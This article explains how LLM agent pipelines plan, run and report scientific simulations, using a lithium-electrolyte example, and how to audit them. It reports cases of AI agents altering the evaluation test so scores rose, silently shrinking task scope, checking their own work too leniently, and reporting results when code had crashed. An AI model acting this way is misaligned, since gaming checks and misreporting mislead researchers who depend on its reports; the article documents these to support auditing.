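# Language-model research pipelines that choose their own simulations, and how to check their results

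## What these research pipelines are

An automated research pipeline is a computer system that takes a research question, works out which simulations could answer it, runs them and writes a report on the result. Large language models make most of the decisions. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a given piece of text, which lets it answer questions, draft plans and write computer code. The models in these pipelines are usually general-purpose, not built for a particular field such as chemistry or astronomy.

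By itself, a language model only returns text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it turns that text into actions, such as writing a file, running a program or submitting a job to a computing cluster, and passes the outcome back so the model can react to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Most pipelines contain several agents. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a plain program, makes the plan, hands out subtasks and collects the results. Each executor is an agent that carries out one kind of subtask, often by operating a single software package.

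A simulation is the use of a model, where "model" has its older meaning: a representation of a physical system that helps people understand, predict or control how the system behaves. (The wording follows the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, whose definitions appear in the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, a reference page for fluid-dynamics software on a NASA site.)

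Scientists were running simulations automatically well before language models arrived. Workflow managers such as Pegasus, Nextflow and Snakemake take a workflow graph, which lists the computing steps and shows which steps need the output of others. They schedule the steps, move the files and handle machine failures. According to *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), the aim was to make results reproducible by writing down the steps, recording where each result came from, and letting someone else rerun the whole workflow.

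None of these workflow managers turns a research question into a graph. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a geneticist who wants to compare mutations in European and African populations on five chromosomes. Someone still has to find the right data files, choose how many parallel tasks suit the cluster and write the configuration. People rarely write down the reasoning behind those choices, so the next person has to reconstruct it from the dataset's documentation. A language model can turn the question into a graph, but the same prompt may produce a different graph on a different day. The repeatability that workflow managers offer then covers only what happens after the graph exists.

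### One question, from start to finish

In an invented example, a battery group wants to know which of two lithium salts gives faster lithium-ion diffusion in a liquid electrolyte at 300 K. The electrolyte fills the space between a battery's electrodes, and lithium ions travel through it whenever the battery charges or discharges.

The orchestrator begins with a plan, in which it has to replace "faster" with something a computer can calculate. The obvious candidate is the diffusion coefficient, D, a measure of how quickly particles spread out through random motion. The answer may depend on how much salt the liquid contains, so the orchestrator includes three concentrations of each salt. A single simulation of a disordered liquid is only one sample, so it simulates each mixture from three random starting arrangements. Two salts, three concentrations and three starts make 18 runs.

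The orchestrator then passes the subtasks to executors: build the 18 boxes of liquid, find a description of the forces between the atoms, write the input files, run the simulations, analyse the output and write the report. An executor or the orchestrator has to choose the type of simulation. A quantum-mechanical calculation derives the forces from the behaviour of the electrons and takes a lot of computing time. Classical molecular dynamics uses ready-made force formulas and can follow many more atoms for much longer. Diffusion in a liquid is slow on the atomic scale, so the pipeline in the example picks classical molecular dynamics.

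An executor then writes an input script for a simulation program such as LAMMPS, a widely used open-source package for molecular dynamics, and submits the job to a cluster. If the program crashes, the executor reads the error message, edits the script and tries again. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues built such a loop at Argonne National Laboratory (*Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*, 2025). A reviewer agent searches the logs for invalid commands, lost atoms or missing files, and the loop repeats until the simulation runs without errors.

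A simulation can run without errors and still not be the one the scientist requested. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) proposes that the agent translate the scientist's intention into an executable specification, while the simulator enforces what is physically admissible. But a box with the wrong salt, or one mistakenly set to 330 K, is physically admissible, so the simulator would not catch either mistake. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) similarly notes that, for simulations that couple several physical processes, documentation and structural checks can establish that an input is permitted but not that it matches the request.

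Once the jobs finish, an analysis agent computes D for each of the 18 runs, averages over the three random starts and compares the salts at each concentration. A writing agent then produces a write-up with text, a table and probably a figure, and the group that asked the question may read only that write-up.

### How molecular dynamics gives a diffusion coefficient

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of every atom in a small box of material. The program starts with a position and a velocity for each atom. A force field, a set of formulas with fitted parameters, gives the force on each atom from the positions of the others. Newton's second law converts force into acceleration, and the program moves all the atoms forward by one time step, typically about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s). Then it recalculates the forces and repeats, often millions of times. The output is a trajectory, which is a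 list of every atom's position at each recorded moment.

To get D from a trajectory, the analysis asks how far the lithium ions have moved after a time t. Averaging the displacement itself is no use, since ions drift in all directions and the average comes out near zero. The analysis therefore squares the distance first and averages over all ions and all starting moments t₀. This is the mean squared displacement:

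MSD(t) = ⟨ |r(t₀ + t) − r(t₀)|² ⟩

Here r is an ion's position and the angle brackets stand for the average. An ion in a liquid collides with its neighbours constantly and soon loses any memory of its original direction, so its path resembles a random walk. After n independent steps of length a, the mean squared distance from the start is na², because the cross terms between different steps average to zero. The number of steps grows in proportion to time, and so does the MSD. Each of the three spatial directions contributes 2Dt, which gives

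MSD = 6Dt at long times, or D = MSD/(6t).

If D is 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, the MSD after one nanosecond is 60 Å² (an ångström, Å, is 10⁻¹⁰ m), so a typical ion has moved just under 8 Å.

This relation holds only at long times. Over very short times an ion moves almost freely and the MSD grows with the square of time, a regime that the documentation of molpy, a molecular-simulation package, describes as ballistic. In practice analysts fit a straight line to the later part of the curve and divide its slope by six to get D. Bullerjahn, von Bülow and Hummer (2020), in *Optimal estimates of self-diffusion coefficients from molecular dynamics simulations*, call linear fits the de facto standard and describe a wide variety of ad hoc ways of handling the early, curved part. Two competent people can therefore get somewhat different values of D from the same trajectory. An agent that fits the wrong part of the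 curve also gets a value, in the right units and perhaps of the right size, and no program reports an error. A mistake like this, which lets the work finish and return plausible but wrong numbers, is a silent error.

### Origins, and the range in 2026

Machines that run their own experiments are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), goes back to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results. It logged its hypotheses in machine-readable form so that people could trace each claim to its origin, but later systems did not always do this.

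Work on language-model pipelines grew quickly after *The AI Scientist* (2024), which presented the first fully automated pipeline for producing whole papers, at roughly $15 each. The papers were about machine learning, so the experiments were training runs, not simulations of physical systems. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), the version published in *Nature* in March 2026, reports that the researchers submitted three generated manuscripts to a conference workshop with the organisers' consent. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. The researchers selected the most promising outputs by hand at each stage but did not edit the papers. They list incorrect implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults.

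By 2026, pipelines of this kind were in use in very different sciences. In materials science, the system of Vriza and colleagues takes a plain-language request about a metal or alloy, creates a crystal structure, finds a force field on the web, runs a LAMMPS job and analyses the output. In cosmology, *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) presents AgenticTuner, which tests settings on an approximation that takes little compute before choosing the next computationally intensive simulation. It matched its target after a median of 8.5 intensive simulations, compared with 17.5 for a standard optimisation method. In genomics, the system of Balis and colleagues turns a question about the 1000 Genomes data into a running workflow. A scientist approves the plan before the system sets up the computers and again before the workflow starts.

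### What open source gives a checker

"Open source" strictly means that anyone may read and reuse the code. The code shows which tools the agents had and which rules the software enforced. The prompts, if the developers publish them, show what instructions the agents received. To find out what happened in a particular run, a checker also needs the run record, which contains the stored code, inputs, logs, random seeds and outputs of everything the pipeline did.

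Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Their sample leans towards machine-learning research, so the shares could well differ for physical simulation.

AgenticTuner logs the parameters, score and computing time of every trial. The agent must also write down its reasoning for the next trial in a lab notebook before it sees the outcome, so a reader can compare what the agent expected with what happened. Vriza and colleagues also published their agents' chat logs, along with the simulation data and a human expert's results for the same tasks.

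Many open-source pipelines depend on a closed language model, which its owner offers as a service without releasing the model itself. AgenticTuner uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The Argonne system uses OpenAI's o3 to judge images of melting crystals, although its developers also tried an openly available model, Qwen3-VL, and found it slightly less accurate on complex structures. A checker can read the prompts and replies but cannot keep a copy of a closed model. If the owner alters or retires the model, nobody can replay the pipeline's decisions.

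Others can still repeat the simulations when the language model is closed, because the simulations run without it. Given the input files and seeds from the battery example, anyone with LAMMPS and enough computer time could repeat the 18 runs and recompute D. The atoms might not follow identical paths on a different machine, but the values of D should agree within their statistical error. However, a closed model prevents outsiders from checking whether the same pipeline would choose the same 18 runs again.

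### Verification, validation and audit

Engineers who work with simulations distinguish verification from validation, which people don't separate in everyday speech. Schwer (2005), in *Verification and validation in computational solid mechanics and the ASME Standards Committee*, uses Pat Roache's definitions, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". In Schwer's example, an engineer wants to know how far the tip of an aircraft wing bends under load and models the wing as a simple beam. To verify the program, the engineer tests it on beam problems with known answers. To validate the model, somebody has to bend a physical model of the wing and measure it to find out whether a wing behaves enough like a simple beam.

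For a pipeline, verification also has to cover whether the agents followed the stated procedure. In the battery example, this means checking whether all 18 runs took place at 300 K, whether the time step was short enough, and whether the analysis fitted the straight part of the MSD curve. Validation means checking whether the force field makes lithium ions move as they do in the real liquid. *Best Practices for Computing Transport Properties*, a guide by Maginn, Messerly and colleagues, points out that comparing a simulated diffusion coefficient with experiment mainly tests the force field rather than the reliability of the method. A good match with a measured value therefore doesn't prove that the procedure was sound, because the errors from a bad fit and a bad force field can cancel out.

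An audit checks the written result against the run record, looking for errors and for claims that the record does not support. For example, the report's table might give a value of D for one salt that came from a run with the other. The reader would then get the wrong answer even though the equations were right and the force field may be excellent.

A clear, well-organised report used to be some sign that its human author had thought about the work, but a language model writes equally smooth prose about sound runs and broken ones. This makes checking the results more important. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a field report on eight scientific software projects, found that agents often expressed confidence when their work contained clear errors, and that they could not reliably judge whether it was scientifically valid. NVIDIA ran a benchmark of 45 agent-built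 simulation pipelines, some for lithium diffusion, and reports that the agents did not check whether the property they had to compute made physical sense. These admissions are more credible because both companies have an interest in selling the technology.

A case from cosmology shows how a write-up can claim more than the underlying work supports. In *Beyond AI as Assistants*, Xu and Borrett (2026) gave their system CosmoEvolve public data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and no particular goal. The system compared maps taken at different frequencies and wrote a manuscript with "scale-cut recommendations" in its title, meaning advice on how much of the maps' fine detail to use. Its plot marks reference cuts at 1,200 and 1,500 on the scale astronomers use for angular detail. The telescope team's own analysis, which included far more extensive tests, supports using the data up to about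 5,000. Xu and Borrett now state that the cuts are not recommendations, urge "much caution" with the results, and thank the colleagues who pointed out an "unfortunate framing" in the first version of their paper.

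## Splitting the research question into subtasks

Most pipelines start from a research question and split it into subtasks. A missing subtask is hard to notice later, because every listed simulation may run correctly and the report may describe them all accurately, even though a comparison that the question required was never run. CosmoEvolve, by contrast, started without a particular goal, so nobody could say beforehand which tests its manuscript should contain.

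A planning agent can write the whole list of subtasks before any work starts, a language model can fill in a form that ordinary code turns into the list, or the agents can revise the list as results come in. These arrangements differ in how repeatable they are, how well they handle surprises and how much a checker has to read.

### A plan fixed before the work starts

CMBAgent is an open-source system of about 30 language-model agents, from a group led at the University of Cambridge. *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how it splits a task. A planner agent proposes a plan for the user's task, and each step consists of a subtask, a set of actions and the agent that will carry them out. A plan reviewer agent then criticises the plan and the planner revises it, for as many rounds as the user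 has specified. The system saves the final plan as a file, and no human has to approve it.

A controller agent then works through the steps in order. It sends reasoning and writing to a "researcher" agent and coding to an "engineer" agent. If the engineer's code crashes, another agent reads the error and suggests a fix, and the engineer tries again. After a set number of failures the session ends, because the design has no way to send a failed step back to the planner. *The Denario project* (2025), which presents a paper-writing system that uses CMBAgent, mentions a further limit on the total number of messages, because agents can get stuck trying to fix the same bug.

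At the end of each step, the system clears the agents' conversation, which roughly halves the cost of a session. It carries forward only a saved context containing the code, its output and the researcher's notes.

Xu and colleagues print one of these plans in full. The user wanted to fit a catalogue of 580 supernovae to estimate two numbers: H₀, the present expansion rate of the universe, and Ω_Λ, the share of its energy that is dark energy. The request included several plots, an uncertainty for each number, a comment on the results and a separate timing test, since the analysis had to finish within minutes on a laptop. The plan had six steps:

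1. Download and clean the data.
2. Write the model and the formula that scores its fit.
3. Do a short run to measure the speed.
4. Do the full run.
5. Make the plots and summary statistics.
6. Comment on the results.

Anyone can hold this list against the request and see that every item has a place.

The sixth step also required the researcher agent to discuss any disagreement between its value of H₀ and the values from other methods, which the user had not asked for. But supernovae alone cannot determine H₀. Their apparent brightness gives their distances relative to each other, and calculating the expansion rate also requires knowing how bright they really are.

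Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, gave CMBAgent almost the same task five times. The four runs that finished all came close to the published Ω_Λ of 0.72, but they also reported a value for H₀ without any warning that the data could not determine it. Rawat and Flek count H₀ as a parameter that the agents added without authorisation, which seems unfair, because the prompt printed in the paper asks for it. The agents planned and did what the user requested, so the fault was in the request, and comparing a plan with the request will not reveal that kind of fault.

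A saved plan makes one session easy to audit, but the next session starts with a new plan. Rawat and Flek also asked CMBAgent how a planet's radius depends on its mass, including the mass that separates Neptune-like planets from Jupiter-like ones. One run put this boundary at about 127 Earth masses and another at about 203. A third used a different form of the model, so its answer could not be compared directly with the others. Rawat and Flek do not trace these differences to the plans, and some may have arisen later, in the code. To repeat a procedure, a user needs to start from the saved plan and code.

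### A form for the model, ordinary code for the graph

The genomics system of Balis and colleagues gives the language model a much smaller job. It has three layers:

- In the semantic layer, a language model reads the question and fills in a structured form called a ResearchIntent. The fields include the populations, the chromosomes, the regions of the genome, the type of analysis and its focus.
- In the deterministic layer, ordinary code turns the completed form into a workflow graph. No language model takes part.
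- The knowledge layer consists of "Skills", which are plain text documents by experts in the field. They contain tables of vocabulary, limits on parameters and advice on where to find data.

Suppose a scientist asks for a comparison of European and African populations in the HLA region, a group of immune-system genes on chromosome 6. The model looks up "European" and "African" in the Skill on populations and finds the codes EUR and AFR. It gets the exact coordinates of the HLA region from a second Skill and a suggested type of analysis from a third. If the question is ambiguous, the system asks the scientist. After the scientist approves the plan, the software fetches the data and counts the rows. The code builds the graph only after this count because the sensible number of parallel jobs depends on the amount of data.

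Balis and colleagues state that identical forms always produce identical workflows, but the workflow graph also depends on the measured data and the available processors. The same analysis might therefore run as more jobs on a larger cluster. Its scientific content stays the same, and the system keeps all the inputs used to build the graph.

The battery question would suit this arrangement. The form would have fields for the two salts, the three concentrations, the three random starts, the temperature of 300 K and the quantity to compute, D. A few lines of code would then write out all 18 runs, without omitting any concentration entered in the form.

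The rest of the pipeline therefore depends on the form. Balis and colleagues tested this step with 150 queries and counted a query as a full match only if every field was right. Claude Opus 4.6 fully matched 44.0% of the queries without any Skills and 83.3% with all five. Most of the gain came from the two vocabulary Skills, on populations and regions, which raised the score to 80.0% by themselves. GPT-5.4 improved similarly, from 39.3% to 80.0%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did best with only the vocabulary Skills, at 70.7%, and adding the other three lowered its score to 62.0%.

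The average hides large differences between kinds of query. Each row of this table covers 30 queries.

| Kind of query | Example | Full match, Claude Opus 4.6 with all Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exact codes | Compare EUR and AFR on chromosome 21 | 100% |
| Common names | Find rare variants in British individuals | 100% |
| Requires inference | Profile genes that affect drug response in South Asians | 86.7% |
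| Information missing | Check TP53 for mutations | 73.3% |
| Invalid terms | Study variants in the "HBP gene" | 56.7% |

Scientists who already use the right codes face little risk of error, but they also have the least need for a language model. Someone new to the dataset will probably ask questions more like those in the lower rows. The test may overstate Opus's performance because Opus 4.6 generated the queries, although a genomics specialist verified them. However, the test covers only the first reading of the query. In real use, the scientist can answer a clarifying question and correct the plan before anything runs.

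If the model fills in a field wrongly and nobody notices, the code will build the same wrong workflow every time, so repeating the analysis from the stored form won't expose the mistake. But a geneticist can check the form's handful of fields in a minute, whereas checking a freshly written program might take an afternoon.

This design limits the system to a narrow range of questions. Balis and colleagues demonstrated the system on a single dataset, and every new field of science needs its own Skills and graph-building code. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes a looser approach that gives general coding agents, such as Claude Code or Codex, a plug-in of eight skills. One skill has the agent write a complete project for the workflow manager Pegasus, including the program that generates the graph. Another has it review the code for common mistakes. The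 skills describe how Pegasus works and contain no biology or physics, so most fields can use them unchanged. However, the checker has new code to read for each workflow.

### A plan that changes with the results

Sometimes the subtasks can't be listed in advance, because the second experiment depends on the result of the first. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system for this situation. The system comes from the company Sakana AI and builds on The AI Scientist.

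The system begins with a task specification, which a researcher can write or leave to a drafting agent. It contains a starting program, a second program that scores any modified version, and the rules for both. The work then proceeds in cycles:

1. An ideation agent reads the results so far. It may not run experiments or change any programs.
2. It writes a contract with a title, a hypothesis that the results could contradict, an ordered plan and a set of rubrics, which are conditions the work has to meet. Software rejects a contract with missing fields.
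3. An execution agent edits the program, runs it, scores it and checks it against the rubrics, within a fixed budget.
4. The conclusions go into a shared memory, which every agent team reads at the start of its next cycle.

Each cycle has a fixed plan, but the plan for the next cycle can be completely different. In one case study, the system had 40 cycles to improve a method that converts a long document into a small add-on for a language model, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having the text in its prompt. The method cuts the document into chunks and makes an add-on for each, and the model tended to mix up facts from different chunks. Redesigning the network and adding new training objectives left accuracy at or below 51.7%. Then the system used the user's question to choose which chunk's add-on to apply, and accuracy rose to 90.8%. Two smaller changes building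 on this raised it to 98.0%. A planner that had to choose six steps at the start could easily have spent them all on redesigning the network.

The case studies are about machine learning, where a run ends with a score and a higher score is better. The battery question has no score to maximise, because answering it means finding two values of D at each concentration and checking whether they differ. A loop of this kind would therefore need another rule for when to stop, such as reaching an agreed statistical error.

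When plans can change, agents also have more opportunities to alter things that should stay the same. In another case study, Lange and colleagues ran a coding agent called Pi three times on the task of improving the training of a language model that solves mathematics problems. In two of the runs, the agent altered the test as well as the training. The original test marked one answer per problem, while the altered version let the model produce several answers and marked the most common one, which raises the accuracy even if the training is no better. The prompt had asked for a better training algorithm without stating that the test had to stay fixed, and no rubric covered this requirement. The automatic checks passed these programs, and the researchers discovered the change only when they audited the runs by hand. On the same task, OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, followed the prompt so strictly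 that it never adjusted the training settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress.

The plan can change while the measure of success stays fixed. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), the user approves the goals, the metrics and the initial plan, and the agent records them before it starts. The agent then repeatedly proposes a change, tests it with the frozen metrics and writes down what it learned. If the Pi runs had used a frozen test out of the agent's reach, the majority vote would not have been possible.

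In some systems, results can change only certain parts of the research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) sorts research agents by what a result can alter, and puts several well-known ones, including Agent Laboratory, in a group where results lead to new code, a new plan or a revised hypothesis but never to a new research idea. CMBAgent has also moved toward letting results change its analysis. In the version that *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025) describes, each new plot is a checkpoint where a model that can interpret images inspects the result. In one of its two modes, an interesting feature in the plot can lead to a further round of analysis that was not in the original plan.

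### Choosing between them

The form is the safest choice for a question whose options are known beforehand, because it gives the most repeatable workflow and the least to read. A fixed plan in plain language can handle a much wider range of questions and is still only a page or so long, but the checker also has to find out whether the code matches the plan. With a changing plan, the checker needs the contract and the outcome of every cycle, including the failed ones, and a second run may take a different course after the first disappointing result. A changing plan is justified when the aim is to find a method or an explanation that nobody could have listed beforehand.

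If the agent can change its plan during a comparison like the one between the two salts, it may report a difference that came from chance. This could happen if the values of D are nearly equal after three starts, and the agent adds more starts until one salt's value looks clearly higher, then stops. The group can avoid this by deciding on the 18 runs, and on when the agent may add more, before any are run. The write-up should then give the result of the original 18 as well as the final result.

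### Whether dividing the work helps

Once there is a plan, one agent can carry out all the steps, or each step can go to a specialist agent. The usual argument for specialists is that a single agent's context, the text a model can use when it produces its next reply, fills up with old error messages and abandoned code after hours of work. A specialist sees only what its own step requires. But details can get lost each time one agent hands work to another.

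Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents*, tested this on tensor-network simulations, which compress the description of many interacting quantum particles until a computer can handle it. They compared three set-ups:

- a single agent that had to work out how to use the simulation package from its source code
- a single agent with about 43,000 tokens (word fragments) of selected documentation in its instructions
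- a coordinating agent with seven specialists, which had the documentation and kept separate contexts. The specialists included a programmer, an agent that ran the jobs and a validator that looked for faulty results.

The three test problems were a magnetic phase transition, a quantum system that loses energy to its surroundings, and the light-driven twist of the molecule retinal, which starts vision. Each model attempted every problem five times in each set-up. A perfect score of 10 required correct science and publication-quality figures.

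With the specialists, DeepSeek-V3.2 got a perfect score in 13 of 15 runs (87%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 8 of 15 (53%). Gemini's undocumented single agent had no perfect runs and averaged 0.87 points out of 10, often reporting results and figures when its code had crashed. The third model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost most of its points because malformed commands ended its runs, especially on the retinal problem. Li and colleagues report a success rate of about 90% in their summary, which fits DeepSeek's results but not Gemini's.

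The fair way to measure the benefit of dividing the work is to compare the specialists with the single agent that had documentation. Gemini's jump from failures to 53% could come partly from the documentation, which the specialists had and the first agent did not. Li and colleagues report that the specialists also did better than the single agent with documentation, but they show those scores in a plot and do not state that agent's success rate.

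Other tests suggest that documentation may account for much of the improvement. Rawat and Flek gave 14 cosmology calculations to GPT-4o-mini, ten times each, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. A single call to the model scored close to 0. CMBAgent, using the same model in a mode without step-by-step planning, scored 0.15 without the manual for the cosmology software and 0.85 with it. Xu and colleagues tested planning more directly and found that it raised CMBAgent's success rate on about 50 short programming problems from 66% to 78%, a difference of six problems. These problems required only a few lines of data-handling code, which is much simpler than running a research project.

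One specialist's mistakes can also create work for other agents. During development, Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek with its reasoning mode turned off, so it answered without working through the problem first. The validator repeatedly reported, wrongly, that the magnet's energy should rise with the applied field, so the coordinator used many steps investigating correct results. The false alarms stopped when the researchers turned reasoning on.

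All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may gain less from splitting the work. In a new pipeline, it makes sense to supply good documentation first and then add specialists where a single agent loses track of the task. The agent that wrote the code may also repeat its own misunderstanding when it reviews the result, which is a separate reason to have another agent check it.

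### Checking that the plan covers the question

A program that checks whether all planned runs have finished can't detect a missing run if its list of expected runs omits it too. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers on topics set by scientists. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels, a type of mathematical function, at two settings, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7. It then wrote a launcher, the script that starts the runs, but included these four families only at n_k = 7. Next it wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, and this program took its list of expected runs from the launcher.

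The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The four planned runs at n_k = 6 had never been scheduled, so a check against the original plan would have shown 41 of 45. The agent later reviewed its work again and still relied on the checker. Every program had worked as written, and there was no error message.

The same thing could easily happen with the battery simulations. If the launcher drops one of the three concentrations, it schedules 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 runs. A checker that takes its list of expected runs from the launcher then reports that all 12 are complete. The final table looks complete too, because it has values for both salts at the two remaining concentrations. If the slower salt overtakes the faster one at the missing concentration, the group will choose the wrong salt for some of its batteries.

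To prevent this, someone should write the checklist from the question before looking at the plan. The battery question names two salts and one temperature but doesn't say how many concentrations to test, so a person in the group has to decide which ones matter for their batteries. Suppose they want the same three that the orchestrator chose, with three random starts for each mixture. The checklist then has 18 rows, each with a salt, a concentration and a start number, all at 300 K. If the orchestrator had planned only two concentrations, the group could find the missing one by comparing the plan with this checklist, but not with a checklist copied from the plan.

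The comparison needs no language model. A short script can check that each of the 18 rows has exactly one matching run. It should check the launcher's list before any simulations start, then check the finished output. The script should read the salt and concentration from the input files, not the file names, since an agent can give a file the right name and the wrong contents. It should list rows without a run, runs without a row, and rows with more than one run. For the faulty launcher, it would report matches for 12 of the 18 rows. The six missing rows would all have the same concentration, which would make the mistake easy to find.

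A second list should cover the results the group expects at the end, since the runs are only part of an answer. Here those results are three comparisons between the salts, one per concentration, each with a statistical error. Next to each result, the checker writes down which data will determine it. In the supernova task, the checker could have noticed at this step that no data would determine H₀.

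Where to look for errors depends on how the pipeline is arranged. With a form, a person compares the fields with the checklist and tests the graph-building code once, on a small case with a known number of runs. With a fixed plan, the person has to compare the checklist with the plan and then with the launcher, because the two were written separately and either may have left something out. If the plan can change, the checklist must also list what has to stay the same, such as the temperature, the formula for D and the part of the curve that the analysis fits. Lange and colleagues' rubrics failed here because nobody had listed the test itself.

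Agents also leave out work on purpose. Lee and colleagues reviewed records of 64 attempts and found that in 21 the agent had reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. A smaller study is sometimes the right decision, especially when computing time is short, but readers should be able to see what was dropped. If the battery group agrees to drop the highest concentration, the six rows for that concentration stay on the checklist, marked as dropped, with the reason and the name of the person who agreed. The report then states that it covers 12 of the 18 runs.

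## Assigning subtasks to language models and tools

Once a plan covers the question, each subtask must go to an executor that can carry it out. In the battery pipeline, one executor runs the 18 simulations and another computes D. Which language model runs each executor is a separate decision, because developers can usually swap the model while keeping the executor's instructions and tools. The wrong executor may lack the tools a subtask needs, and a weak model may misuse the tools even in the right executor.

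If the kinds of subtask are known beforehand, the plan can specify an executor for each step, as CMBAgent's plans do. A pipeline needs to choose executors at run time mainly when people type requests in their own words.

### How a supervisor picks an executor

*A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory assistant for catalysis research. A supervisor agent passes each request to one or more of six executors. They handle literature review, data analysis, hypotheses, simulation of nanoparticle growth, segmentation (finding and tracking nanoparticles in images and videos) and uncertainty quantification, which suggests the most informative next experiments.

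The supervisor uses an open-source library described on PyPI's *LangGraph Multi-Agent Supervisor* page. The supervisor's model receives its instructions, the conversation so far and one "handoff tool" for each executor. It picks an executor by calling that executor's tool. The software then starts the executor and, by default, gives it the whole conversation. The executor's reply goes back to the supervisor, which can answer the user or call another executor.

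The choice therefore depends on how well the request's wording matches the executors' descriptions. One test request was for a statistical analysis of particle sizes from tracking results. The supervisor sent it to the data analysis agent, apparently because of the word "analysis", although the segmentation agent does the tracking. Three of the executors submit batch jobs to the cloud, and Acharya and colleagues suspect that the word "job" caused several other mix-ups.

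LangChain no longer maintains its langgraph-supervisor library. Its guide *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor* recommends making each executor an ordinary tool of a main agent. In the guide's example, the executor receives only a short query written by the main agent. If the battery query omits "300 K", the executor may choose 298 K, a common value for room temperature.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reduces this risk by having agents hand over work only as files with a fixed layout. The system builds engineering simulations. Its execution agent works from an approved plan without seeing the original task again, so each step of the plan must contain every value that the step needs.

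### What the success rates count

Acharya and colleagues summarise their results in three percentages, each of which counts something different:

- **90% correct routing.** Two language models wrote 120 test requests, 20 for each executor. The supervisor chose the intended executor for 108 of them.
- **97.5% of synthetic tasks completed.** For 117 of the same 120 requests, the system returned a reply within ten minutes that was neither empty nor a refusal. Nobody scored whether the reply was correct.
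- **91% of "real-world" tasks completed.** These were 2,786 questions from ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark. The system answered 2,521 of them, rightly or wrongly. Its overall score for correct answers was 61%, close to the 64% of the best model in the original ChemBench paper.

The completion rate does not reflect every routing error. The supervisor misrouted 12 requests, but only three requests in total were not counted as completed, so at least nine misrouted requests counted as successes. The supervisor was least accurate with requests meant for the simulation agent, routing 15 of 20 correctly, yet 19 of the 20 counted as completed. With only 20 requests, the true rate of correct routing for this agent could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

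The routing score also depends on self-reporting, because the test required the system to name the agents and tools it had used. A log written by the software would be better evidence.

Four experts, with two to more than 20 years of experience, then each wrote a test case from their daily work, describing how they would do the task by hand and what would count as success. The system completed three of the four cases to their satisfaction. In the failed case, the supervisor did not reach the hypothesis agent, and the expert got the desired result by selecting that agent directly. These cases are better evidence of usefulness than the completion rates, but there were only four.

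Real requests are probably harder to route than the 120 synthetic ones, which the language models wrote from the executors' own prompts. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) tested routing in an office assistant with up to 110 agents. Scores were 10 to 15 percentage points lower on real requests than on synthetic ones. Going from 10 agents to 110 lowered the scores of three models by 16 to 23 points, partly because general-purpose agents took requests meant for specialists. Narrowing 584 tools to the 20 closest matches before routing recovered 10 to 11 points. A simulation pipeline with six clearly different executors should misroute requests less often than an office assistant with several email programs.

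### Choosing the model that runs an executor

*Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) directly compares seven language models on one task. The simulation represents sand as 5,000 spheres and compresses them. The agent had to adjust four parameters until the simulated sand matched a laboratory test in stiffness, peak strength and rate of expansion, within a set tolerance for each. Each model made three attempts, with the same agent software and simulation tools and no human help. Each attempt allowed eight hours and 12 submissions to YADE, an open-source simulation program.

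| Model | Sessions that met all targets | Context at the end (thousands of tokens) | Cost per session (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 3 | 85 | 1.69–1.99 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | 45–65 | 0.36–0.64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 of 3 | 138–180 | 1.93–3.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 of 3 | 133–172 | 2.63–4.93 |
| Qwen3.8-max-0902 | 3 of 3 | 195–256 | 3.74–6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 of 3 | 203–403 | 0.73–1.81 |
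| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 3 of 3 | 164–176 | 0.10–0.13 |

The token column gives the length of the text in the model's context when the session ended, not the total that the session used.

Twenty of the 21 sessions succeeded, and the cheapest model produced the closest match. But three sessions per model are too few to rank the models, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time would complete all three about half the time. For a budget, the useful figure is the cost per accepted result, including the cost of failed sessions.

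The task also suited cheap models because the agent could compare its result with the laboratory values after each simulation and try again. The battery question has no known answer to compare against, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether a cheap model could choose a suitable force field.

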